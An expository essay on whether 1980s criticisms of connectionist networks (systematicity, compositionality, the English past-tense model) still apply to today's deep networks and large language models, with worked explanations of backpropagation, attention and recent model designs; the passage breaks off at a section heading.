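# Deep networks and the connectionist models of the 1980s: which old criticisms still apply

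## The old dispute and the charge that critics attack a strawman

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science that explains mental abilities, such as reading or forming the past tense of a verb, with artificial neural networks, which are simplified mathematical models of networks of brain cells. It revived in the 1980s as a rival to the then standard view that the mind works like a computer program operating on symbols. Critics replied that such networks could not account for language and thought.

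The networks behind current AI systems descend from the connectionist models that psychologists built in the 1980s and 1990s to explain particular abilities. People still raise the old criticisms of those models against the newer networks, whose defenders call this attacking a strawman. Judging that complaint requires distinguishing the older models from today's deep networks, which have many layers and train on very large amounts of data.

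### How a network computes and learns

A network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a positive or negative number called its weight. A unit contributes its activation times the connection's weight to the unit at the other end, which adds up its contributions and turns the sum into its own activation. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, a unit with a threshold of 0.65 switches on when its inputs sum to 0.7 and stays off when they sum to 0.2. What a network does depends mostly on its weights, and a network that connects each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units already has 10,000 of them.

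Units between input and output form a hidden layer. Some tasks are impossible without one. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose there is no hidden layer, and the output unit comes on when the weighted sum of its inputs, with weights w1 and w2, exceeds a threshold t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. Either input alone must switch it on, so w1 and w2 are each greater than t. But then w1 + w2 is also greater than t, so the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. Two hidden units solve the problem. The first comes on if at least one input is on, the second comes on only if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first.

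Nobody sets thousands of weights by hand. For a network without hidden units there is a simple learning procedure, the delta rule:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the sending unit

If the output should be 1 but is 0.6, the sending unit's activation is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.04. A hidden unit has no desired output, so the rule cannot be applied to the weights leading into it. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, calculates an error term for the hidden unit. It multiplies the error at each output unit by the weight that links the hidden unit to it, and adds the results. The calculation also includes a factor for the slope of the activation function. The procedure repeats layer by layer back to the input.

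### What the connectionists claimed

Their opponents thought of the mind as a symbolic system, one that stores structured expressions and applies rules to their parts. Philosophers call this a classical architecture. For example, a rule might take any sentence of the form "p and q" and return p. Given "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower", it would return "Fred likes broccoli".

In 1986 Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which described knowledge as stored in a network's weights, with no separate list of rules. In their account, a network uses distributed representations, meaning that it represents each thing as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. For example, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, represented vowels and consonants as two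 characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, rather than using a separate unit for each category. Connectionists pointed out that such networks learn from examples, cope with noisy input, and get gradually worse when they lose units, whereas a conventional program tends to crash.

Connectionists disagreed about how much followed from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* distinguishes radical connectionists, who wanted to remove symbolic processing from the theory of mind, from implementational ones, who thought the brain's network carries out symbolic processing and wanted to know how. The radicals also tried to account for logic and mathematics. According to *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay defending the connectionist view, a chapter of the 1986 volumes proposed that people are good at recognizing patterns and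 poor at logic, and that they manage formal reasoning by writing symbols down and working on them one easy step at a time. With practice, the chapter proposed, they internalize an approximation of the procedure.

### The critics

Much of the criticism turns on three properties of language and thought, which the sentence "John loves Mary" can illustrate.

- Compositionality: the parts of an expression and the way they combine fix its meaning. "John loves Mary" means what it does because of its three words and because "John" comes before the verb.
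- Systematicity: a mind that can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".
- Productivity: people can produce and understand an unlimited number of new expressions, for instance by going on from "Ann thinks that John loves Mary" to "Bill doubts that Ann thinks that John loves Mary".

The best-known critics raised different objections. In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince attacked Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense, partly because it did badly on some new regular verbs. The same year the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could explain systematic thought only by implementing a symbolic system. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a network could lose what it had learned when it learned something new. From 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus,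 a former student of Pinker's, argued that the usual kind of network does not extend a rule to items unlike those in its training.

### The strawman charge

Buckner (2019) gave the careful version of the complaint in *Deep Learning*, arguing that deep networks differ in structure and mathematical properties from the shallow ones philosophers had discussed in the 1980s and 1990s. Deep networks had also passed limits predicted for AI in recognizing objects in natural photographs and in playing Go, and there was no generally accepted explanation of why they worked so well. If this is right, we can infer little about a deep network from a weakness in a three-layer one until somebody shows that both share the cause of that weakness.

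The same year, after OpenAI released GPT-2, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, a blogger complained more bluntly that good arguments about connectionism were coming back in cruder form as bad arguments about deep learning. The blogger's main evidence was Marcus's 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, in which Marcus protested that people kept taking him for an enemy of all neural networks, when he opposed only those with very little built-in structure that learn by backpropagation. He even held that the more successful connectionist models were those that implemented operations over variables, in some cases without their builders noticing.

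The blogger reasoned that, by that standard, GPT-2's fluent writing should have interested Marcus a great deal, because either the network had come to handle compositional structure in a way its wiring did not make obvious, or much of what we call language does not require such structure. Marcus instead objected in 2019 that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, although directness had not mattered in 2001.

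About a year later the blogger took back part of this. New results suggested that older designs might do about as well as GPT-2's design, the transformer, given enough data and computing power. The transformer also seemed to work for images and mathematics, so it probably had no special aptitude for language. The post had also confused the transformer's structure with what Marcus wanted, which was human knowledge deliberately built into the network. The transformer has more structure than the networks of the 1980s, but nobody designed that structure to encode facts about grammar.

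The retraction matters because it exposes a tension in the defence of deep learning. The success of deep networks counts against Marcus only if they belong to the family of models he criticized, and in that case he was not attacking a strawman. A defender therefore can't cite that success against an objection and also dismiss the same objection as an attack on a strawman.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus has answered the charge several times. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay in Nautilus magazine, he denied that he rejects deep learning. He called it a terrific tool for classifying what we perceive, such as syllables and objects, and wanted to combine it with symbolic methods for reasoning and language. He wrote that his 1998 experiments still held, because Brendan Lake, Marco Baroni and others had since found similar failures in newer networks. He thought those networks lacked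 a way to bind a variable to a value and operate on it, as in x = y + 2, where the same operation works for any value of y.

Four years later, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus granted that his book had dealt with "basically 3-layer forerunners" of today's systems. He concluded from their failures only that nothing guarantees a network will learn to manipulate symbols. But he thought the difficulties stressed by the critics of 1988 remained, and cited Minerva, a mathematical language model from Google, which struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. That example is now out of date, since by 2026 language models were settling open problems in mathematics, including the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years.

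The same essay makes a more durable distinction between how a system comes about and how it works once it exists. Marcus sorted systems into those that have symbol manipulation from the start, those that lack it but can learn it, and those that cannot learn it fully even with adequate training. He wrote that he had never denied that learning was possible. With some caveats, he put the deep networks of 2022 in the third group.

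Since 2025 Marcus has said less about networks failing and more about successful systems not being pure networks. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he still described neural networks as good at learning and weak at generalization, and symbolic systems as the reverse. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he counted Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code among "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine the two. Its leaked source code contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much of it ordinary if-then rules that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized. He was similarly cautious about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stressed the months of guidance from Alpöge, a mathematician, and the use of Lean, a symbolic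 proof checker with a library of over two million lines. He doubted that the method would carry over to other fields, because few of them have anything like Lean.

These examples are better evidence about products than about networks. Engineers wrote the if-then rules in Claude Code and the code of Lean, so the usefulness of those parts does not show what the network beside them can or cannot do. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is closer to the old question. On unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of how each puzzle worked and then used them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating", but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. If it is robust, Astra would seem to be a system that learns to manipulate symbols, and in 2022 Marcus thought deep networks were not such systems. He has also complained,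 with reason, that outsiders cannot check such things. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, noted that the company had disclosed nothing about the architecture or the failure rate.

Connectionists draw the opposite conclusion from the same successes. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* compares two systems that attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024 a DeepMind system that reasoned in Lean, on problems that people had translated by hand, reached the silver-medal standard. A year later a system that worked in ordinary language from start to finish reached gold. Removing the symbolic constraint had helped. The essay concludes that equations, programs and proof checkers are tools, for a network as for a human mathematician, and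 that the intelligence lies in seeing which step to try.

Marcus and his opponents now largely agree that capable systems use symbols. They disagree about whether using symbols makes the system, or the mind, symbolic, and further successes in mathematics won't settle that.

### What networks can do and what they explain

Part of the trouble is that the dispute mixes two questions, which Pinker separated in a 2022 letter. The engineering question is whether larger deep networks will produce better and more humanlike AI, and the scientific question is whether people think and speak the way these networks do. The two are only loosely related. A network has to be able to do what people do to be a good theory of how they do it, but even a network that can may work quite differently, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

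Pinker's evidence on the scientific question was mostly about learning. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, which he estimated to be about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Children need people and surroundings to make sense of what they hear, and GPT-3 had only text. Children's early speech also looks nothing like the output of a half-trained network. Better performance by later models does not answer any of these points. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a finished network can be a reasonable model of how a brain performs a task even if the way it learned is biologically implausible.

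The old critics also addressed different questions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about explanation. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of simple units can compute logical functions, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is easy to prove that a network can do whatever a symbolic processor can, since it can be wired to copy a computer's circuits. An impressive network therefore does not answer their argument. Marcus, by contrast, predicted in 1998 that certain networks would fail at certain tasks, so success on those tasks would count directly against his objection.

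This suggests asking whether each old objection depended on a feature of the networks that has since changed. For example, in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks without a hidden layer cannot solve the exclusive-or problem. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to networks with hidden layers. They also suspected that nobody would find a way to train networks with hidden layers, but backpropagation later provided one. Deep networks still learn by backpropagation, so pointing out that networks are now larger is not enough to dismiss an objection based on how backpropagation adjusts weights.

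## What changed between the networks of the 1980s and those of today

A connectionist model of the 1980s was usually a small network that learned one task. Its closest relatives today are large language models, which do many tasks, such as answering questions and writing programs. Two of the biggest with published designs come from China. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to its model card. The table compares these two with the older networks, for which it gives rough ranges.

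| Feature | Connectionist models of the 1980s | Large language models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Hand-designed code of fixed size, often one unit per word | A learned vector for each word piece, with room for about a million pieces |
| Layers | Usually three, counting input and output | 61 in DeepSeek-V4, 93 in Kimi K3 |
| Weights | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4, 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3 |
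| Training data | Hundreds to tens of thousands of examples | 33 trillion word pieces for DeepSeek-V4 |
| Training goal | One narrow task, such as forming the past tense | Predicting the next word piece, then training on instructions and by reinforcement |
| Written steps | None | Often long written reasoning before the answer |

### Input and depth

Suppose a 1980s network has to read three-word sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The simplest code gives each place in the sentence its own block of 1,000 input units and switches on one unit per block. The network then has 3,000 input units and no room for a fourth word. It also has separate weights for "Mary" in first place and "Mary" in third place, so whatever it learns about one has no effect on the other. Modelers often designed cleverer codes, such as the sound features used as input to the past-tense network of 1986, but this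 made it hard to tell how much of a result came from the code.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Kimi K3 uses about 160,000 different tokens. Each token has its own vector, a list of thousands of numbers that training adjusts. "Mary" starts with the same vector wherever it appears. Words with similar vectors have similar effects on the rest of the network, so if the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are close together, most of what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

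Fetching a vector is the same calculation as switching on one of 160,000 input units and reading off the weights that lead from it, so it is less of a break with the past than it looks. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton trace the idea to Rumelhart and colleagues, who showed on toy data in the 1980s that a network could learn such vectors. Bengio's group later did the same with real sentences.

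Deep networks were harder to train in the 1980s than they are today. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the activation function at every layer it passes. The usual activation function in the 1980s was the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. Its slope at activation a is a(1 − a), so it never exceeds 0.25. After ten layers, these factors alone shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, and the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, list several remedies, including rectified linear units, whose slope is 1 whenever their input is above zero. Computing power has also grown, perhaps a million-fold since the early 1990s.

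More layers let a network build complex features out of simpler ones. Bengio and colleagues note that deep networks often generalize better than shallow ones with the same number of weights, so the benefit of depth doesn't come only from having more weights.

### Attention

Before 2017, most networks that processed language were recurrent. A recurrent network, such as the one Jeffrey Elman built around 1990, reads one word at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a vector that has to hold everything the network will need later. If the tenth word depends on the first, the information has to persist through the eight updates in between. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which removed this bottleneck with attention, a mechanism that lets each position take information directly from any other position it has access to.

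The mechanism works in four steps.

1. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices of weights. This produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. In the intuitive account of Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, the query stands for the information a position needs, the key for the kind of information it has, and the value for the content it will pass on.
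2. To see how well a query matches a key, the network multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the products. It divides this score by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.
4. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

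With all the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure is a single formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d) V

Suppose that in "John loves Mary", the position of "Mary" needs to receive the name of the person who loves her. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last word can draw on all three. With d = 4, and so √d = 2, the query at "Mary" is (2, 2, 0, 0). The keys are (2, 2, 0, 0) for "John", (0, 0, 2, 0) for "loves" and (0, 0, 0, 2) for "Mary".

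| Word | Query times key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.96 |
| loves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Mary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

If the values are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), the result is about (9.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the content of "John" has reached the position of "Mary" almost intact. A conventional program that looked up the same item would return (10, 0, 0), with nothing mixed in from the other two words.

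Dividing by √d helps the network learn. Longer vectors tend to give larger products, and large scores push softmax to extremes where a small change in a score barely changes the weights. Without the division, the score for "John" would be 8 and its weight 0.999. The weight would then respond to a change in the score only about a fiftieth as strongly, and the gradient passing through the softmax would shrink accordingly.

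In the transformer, unlike the three-block network, the route that information takes depends on the input. In the older network, a given weight joins the same input unit to the same hidden unit whatever the sentence. If the transformer's sentence becomes "John secretly loves Mary", the same three matrices compute the queries, keys and values at all four positions. As long as the key at "John" still matches the query at "Mary", the content at "John" now travels three places instead of two. The extra word requires no new weights, and anything learned in these matrices applies at every position.

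An old feedforward network multiplies activations by fixed weights. Attention also multiplies activations by other activations, since the 0.96 in the example is computed from the words. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a transformative addition to neural networks, although they point out that some earlier recurrent networks already multiplied activations together.

Attention does not provide word order. Its weighted sum is the same in whatever order the keys and values are listed, so designers have to supply position information separately.

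A transformer layer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Kimi K3 has 96 heads per layer. The result then goes through a feedforward network with a hidden layer, much like a model from the 1980s, with the same weights at every position. In Kimi K3, this part consists of 896 sub-networks, and the model selects 16 of them for each word piece, so it uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time.

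Training, rather than the designers, determines what each attention head looks for, and some heads end up with identifiable functions. For example, induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word piece and pass on whatever followed it.

### Training and written steps

The older networks learned each task from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as verbs and their past tenses. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it predicts the next piece of ordinary text, so the text itself supplies the correct outputs. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's previous model, which trained on 15.5 trillion pieces of text. DeepSeek-V4 trained on about twice as many.

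Developers then train the network for particular uses. DeepSeek made separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. It trained each one first to imitate good examples, then with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists. So a present-day network has been trained extensively on formal tasks as well as on predicting text.

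Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps partly because it lets them do more computation in sequence. A transformer handles the positions of a text in parallel, passing each through a fixed number of layers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that for many problems, extra parallel computation cannot replace more steps in sequence. Writing provides those steps because each piece of text the model writes becomes part of its next input. A 93-layer model that writes 1,000 pieces before answering has run 93,000 layers one after another.

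Russin and colleagues report a test in which GPT-3 had to interpret new combinations of commands in a small artificial language. With the same weights, it got 16.7% right when given a standard prompt and 99.7% when given prompts that led it through the problem in steps. Companies now train models to work in steps, and Kimi K3 does so by default, with no setting to turn it off. This makes it less of a concern that GPT-3's success depended on the wording of the prompt, which could be seen as a sign of fragility. Working in steps also resembles what the connectionists of 1986 proposed about formal reasoning in people.

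### Learning from examples in the input

Unlike the learning described so far, in-context learning does not change the network's weights. If the input contains five restaurant reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and then a sixth with no mark, a large language model will usually continue with the right label, even if nobody trained it to sort reviews. It picks up the task from the examples, but does not retain what it learned from them if they are missing from the next input. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, made this ability widely known in 2020.

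A network can acquire such an ability through meta-learning, or training on many small learning problems instead of one big one. Each problem, called an episode, has a few examples to learn from and some test questions. The answers differ from episode to episode, so memorizing them doesn't help, but a good method for working out answers from the examples helps in every episode.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, distinguish two versions of metalearning. In one, the goal is to find starting weights from which the network can learn any new problem with a little further training. In the other, the network uses the same weights for every problem and receives examples of the problem in its input, which gives in-context learning.

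One example uses pictures of objects. Suppose the correct answer in every episode is to extend a category by shape. After enough episodes, the network should extend a new category by shape too. If the answers in the same episodes had favored color, it should extend the new category by color. The networks in the two cases have the same design and learning procedure but generalize differently.

The technical term for such a preference is "inductive bias", which means whatever leads a learner to choose one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. Griffiths and colleagues describe someone who hears that "1, 2 → 3" is a valid string and has to suggest another. That string allows both "3, 4 → 5", which continues the pattern of counting, and "3, 4 → 3", which keeps the final 3.

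Language models' training text contains plenty of material that works like a series of episodes, although nobody designs it that way. For example, a story introduces a character and refers back to her, or a program defines a function and then calls it. To predict what comes next, the network has to use information it has just received. For this reason, Russin and colleagues treat pretraining as a kind of meta-learning. They describe two learning processes in one network. Gradient descent slowly changes the weights during training, and the trained network then learns quickly from its input through its activations alone. The fast process can have inductive biases that the slow one lacks.

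A criticism that rests on how backpropagation adjusts weights may be right about that slow process and still fail to predict what the finished network does with examples in its input. The same design can also behave very differently in different experiments, depending on how it was trained. When a transformer starts from random weights and trains only on a small artificial task, its behavior depends mostly on that task and the general tendencies of its design and of gradient descent. A pretrained transformer also has what it learned from trillions of word pieces. Griffiths and colleagues note that new designs trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still fail to generalize systematically, whereas large pretrained models do much better. A failure by a network trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence about pretrained networks, and a pretrained network's success doesn't show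 that its design was responsible.

In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that critics faulted networks for lacking abilities that their training had never rewarded, and that this led researchers to underestimate what networks could do. For example, a network that trains on one task after another is scored only on the current task, so it is not penalized for forgetting the earlier ones. Irie and Lake also point out that meta-learning does not require a transformer, since Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had earlier made it work with a recurrent network.

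There are two reasons for caution. First, practice seems to help networks mainly with the kinds of problem they have practiced. In a 2023 meta-learning experiment, the network could not handle completely new kinds of problem. Second, language models get their useful biases from human language, mathematics and computer code, all of which Griffiths and colleagues regard as products of symbolic systems. A critic can reasonably say that the networks took their structure from people, which leaves open where people got it. But this differs from the criticism that networks cannot acquire the structure at all.

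### What has stayed the same

Today's networks work in the same basic way as those of the 1980s. Units still add up weighted inputs, and the vector for a word is still a distributed representation. Networks still learn by gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and backpropagation still calculates that direction. DeepSeek-V4 uses a recent method called Muon to set the size and form of each step, but Muon works from the same gradients.

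Researchers disagree about whether anything relevant to the old criticisms has changed. Russin and colleagues observe that the transformer has no built-in rules and no built-in sensitivity to the parts of a sentence, the features Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized earlier networks for lacking. They see no reason to assume in advance that attention or size would make up for that. Griffiths and colleagues, by contrast, stress that the transformer resembles a conventional computer. A program can use the contents of one memory location to find another, and attention does something similar when information at one position determines which position the network reads from next.

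I think these points are compatible, but the second is easy to overstate. Attention lets a network fetch an item from wherever it is, but the network still has to learn from data which item to fetch.

### Design or scale

Russin and colleagues call scale the main difference between the two generations. The history of image recognition partly supports this view. In 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate in a contest to recognize a thousand kinds of object. According to Bengio and colleagues, it was basically the sort of network that Yann LeCun had been developing for years. It learned from more than a million labeled images and ran on fast graphics processors. But it also used rectified linear units, which made it practical to train. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, gives more weight to such design changes, crediting depth and specialized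 components along with data and computing power.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train language models rose about ten-million-fold over a decade. By the same estimate, better methods made each unit of computation about 22,000 times as effective between 2012 and 2023. If both figures are right, the increase in computation contributed more than better methods did, but the methods still contributed substantially.

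Gundlach and colleagues then asked where the 22,000 came from. They trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network from 1997 whose gates help it keep information over longer stretches. Both types improved with more computation, but the transformers improved faster. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a fairly modest level of predictive accuracy. They needed 29 times as much to reach a higher level, and the trend implies a factor of about 77 at the scale of large training runs in 2017. The researchers also tested changes made to the transformer since 2017, which gave a small advantage that stayed about the same at every size.

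So the benefit of a design can depend on scale. This also qualifies the blogger's later suspicion that older designs could match GPT-2's, because the older design keeps improving but needs ever more resources relative to the newer one. The evidence is limited, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The LSTMs also had only one recurrent layer, although two layers did worse at the sizes tested.

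Newer recurrent networks have done much better. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, analyzed 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights. Their xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, predicted text more accurately than a transformer given the same amount of computation, across almost the whole range. This is probably because its recurrent step takes less computation than attention, which leaves more for a larger network. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and they compared it with a transformer design from 2023. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only transformers benefit from scale. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) also found that its recurrent network improved smoothly with more weights, a larger memory or longer texts, though only on a collection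 of simple stories.

Some of the largest models now use recurrence again. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent despite its name. It keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each word piece. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model with the same kind of layer, explains the update. The layer uses the new piece's key to retrieve a value from memory, compares it with the new value, and writes the difference back. This is the delta rule, which older networks used to train their weights from the difference between desired and actual output. Here it updates a short-term memory as the network processes text.

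Designers have brought recurrence back to reduce the computing resources that models need. Ordinary attention has to store keys and values for every earlier piece of text. Using some assumed dimensions, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 24 gibibytes of memory for this at a million pieces, and that a version with ordinary attention throughout would need about a hundred times as much. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind the model, says that changes to the design, the data and the training method together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into performance. Both Kimi K3 and the AliceAI model still use full attention in about a quarter of their layers, which gives those layers direct access to everything earlier in the text.

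The switch from recurrent networks to transformers is therefore a poor defense of today's networks against the old criticisms, because the two designs are merging and both improve with scale. But nearly all comparisons of the two measure how well a network predicts ordinary text on average. The critics were asking about sentences and words that differ systematically from anything in the training data, and a network can get better at predicting ordinary text without getting much better at handling those.

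## The English past tense

The way people form the past tense of English verbs has been a central test case in this dispute since 1986. Most verbs take "-ed", which speakers pronounce as a t after a voiceless consonant ("sacked"), as a d after a vowel or a voiced consonant ("sagged"), and as an extra syllable after t or d ("patted"). Fewer than 200 verbs are irregular. Some form small families, such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang". Others, such as "go, went", follow no pattern, and speakers have to memorize them.

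Children do more than memorize past tenses. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko introduced the wug test, which asks people to inflect an invented word. If children hear about a man who knows how to "wug", they say that he "wugged" yesterday. They also say "comed" and "breaked", often after a period of saying "came" and "broke" correctly. One explanation is that they have learned a rule for adding "-ed". Rumelhart and McClelland built their network to show that there could be another explanation.

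### The 1986 network

The network had to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. Verbs vary in length, but the network had a fixed number of input units. Rumelhart and McClelland got around this by coding each word as the set of its three-sound fragments, with # marking the beginning and the end. "Cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#. Tens of thousands of such fragments are possible, so they broke each one into triples of sound features. For example, the fragment "ipt" switches on a unit that stands for a vowel followed by a voiceless sound followed by an interrupted one. This reduced the number of units and let similar words share some of them.

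The network had 460 input units, each connected directly to each of 460 output units, so it had 211,600 weights and no hidden layer. An output unit came on if its weighted input was above zero. During training, a form of the delta rule corrected a unit's weights whenever that unit was wrongly on or off. Each output unit therefore learned its own yes-or-no classification of the input, independently of the others.

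The network output a set of features, and finding the word that best fits such a set is a hard search problem. For each test verb, Rumelhart and McClelland listed a few likely answers by hand, such as "break", "broke", "brake" and "braked", and chose the one whose code was closest to the output. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) reports that the network's data contained 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular, and that none were held out for testing.

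In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) credits the network with adding "-ed" to some novel verbs and thinks it did surprisingly well for such a simple design. Like children, the network formed the past tense of some irregular verbs correctly before it started to produce forms like "breaked" and "taked".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Part of Pinker and Prince's 1988 critique concerned the model's code for words, which does not record how often a fragment occurs or where. They gave an example from Oykangand, an Australian language, in which "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight". The two words contain the same fragments, so the code cannot distinguish them.

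| Word | Fragments in order | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|
| algal | #al, alg, lga, gal, al# | #al, alg, lga, gal, al# |
| algalgal | #al, alg, lga, gal, alg, lga, gal, al# | #al, alg, lga, gal, al# |

Since the two words have the same code, no amount of training could make the network treat them differently. The code also failed to capture real similarities. "Slit" and "silt" have no fragment in common, even though they contain the same four sounds. Neighboring sounds often change places as a language changes, as when English "brid" became "bird".

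Other objections concerned the network's output. Pinker and Prince estimated that it favored the correct past tense for only about 67% of English verbs. In some errors, such as "ated" for "eat", it both changed the verb and added "-ed". It also gave regular verbs irregular forms, such as "pang" for "ping". Children seldom make either mistake. When Sandeep Prasada and Pinker tested the network again in 1993, it produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "imin" for the invented verb "smeeb".

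The child-like learning curve depended on the order of training. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network almost entirely on irregular verbs and then added many regular ones at once, which made it add "-ed" to irregular verbs too. They justified this order by saying that young children know mostly irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the proportion of regular verbs in speech to children stays constant, and that children's own early vocabulary is not skewed toward irregular verbs.

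They had several further complaints:

- The network learned only one inflection. The "-s" in "sacks" and "sags" varies with the preceding sound much as "-ed" does, but a second network trained on "-s" could not benefit from what the first had learned.
- The network received only sounds, so it had to give "write" and "right" the same past tense, although people say "wrote" and "righted".
- It could easily have learned to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", which no human language does.

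### A rule and a memory

Pinker and Prince proposed that people use two mechanisms to form the past tense. A speaker looks for a stored irregular form and uses it if there is one. Otherwise, the speaker applies a rule that copies the verb and adds "-ed". The memory for irregulars could be something like a network, because irregular patterns spread to similar words.

This theory predicts that similarity matters for irregular forms but not for regular ones. Prasada and Pinker found that pattern in people. "Splang" sounds more natural as the past tense of "spling" than "nast" does for "nist", because "spling" resembles "sing" and "ring". But "ploamphed" sounds no worse than "plipped", although "ploamph" resembles no familiar verb. The theory also explains why people avoid blends, since the rule adds "-ed" to the verb and not to an irregular form from memory.

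By 2001 researchers had published at least 21 connectionist models of inflection, and Marcus judged them by three criteria. A good model should add "-ed" to unfamiliar-sounding verbs, as people do with "outgorbacheved". It should be able to treat a rare ending as the default, because the German plural "-s" behaves much like English "-ed" even though it applies to fewer than 10% of nouns. It should also avoid blends.

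Most models that used a single network to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense failed. In Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman's 1993 model, 6.8% of responses were blends like "ated" and under 1% were errors like "eated". Preschool children show the reverse, with about 4% errors like "eated" and under 1% blends. The model also almost never applied the regular pattern to new verbs when regular verbs made up less than half of its vocabulary.

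Only three models in the survey met all three criteria, and each had a built-in way to pass the verb through unchanged. In the one by Mary Hare, Jeffrey Elman and Kim Daugherty, fixed connections carried the verb to a second network, which suppressed the "-ed" form if a strong irregular candidate was available. They offered the model as an alternative to rules and attributed its success to its hidden layer. Marcus and Justin Halberda removed the hidden layer, and the model did just as well on unfamiliar words. When they removed the second network instead, the model produced many more blends than people do. These results were good evidence that the model succeeded because of the part that worked like Pinker and Prince's theory.

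The survey as a whole is less decisive. Marcus had helped develop the rule-and-memory theory, and his criteria follow its predictions closely. Many entries in his results are marked "not tested". One network without a separate route for regular verbs avoided blends, but there were no results for it on the other two criteria.

### Networks that write one sound at a time

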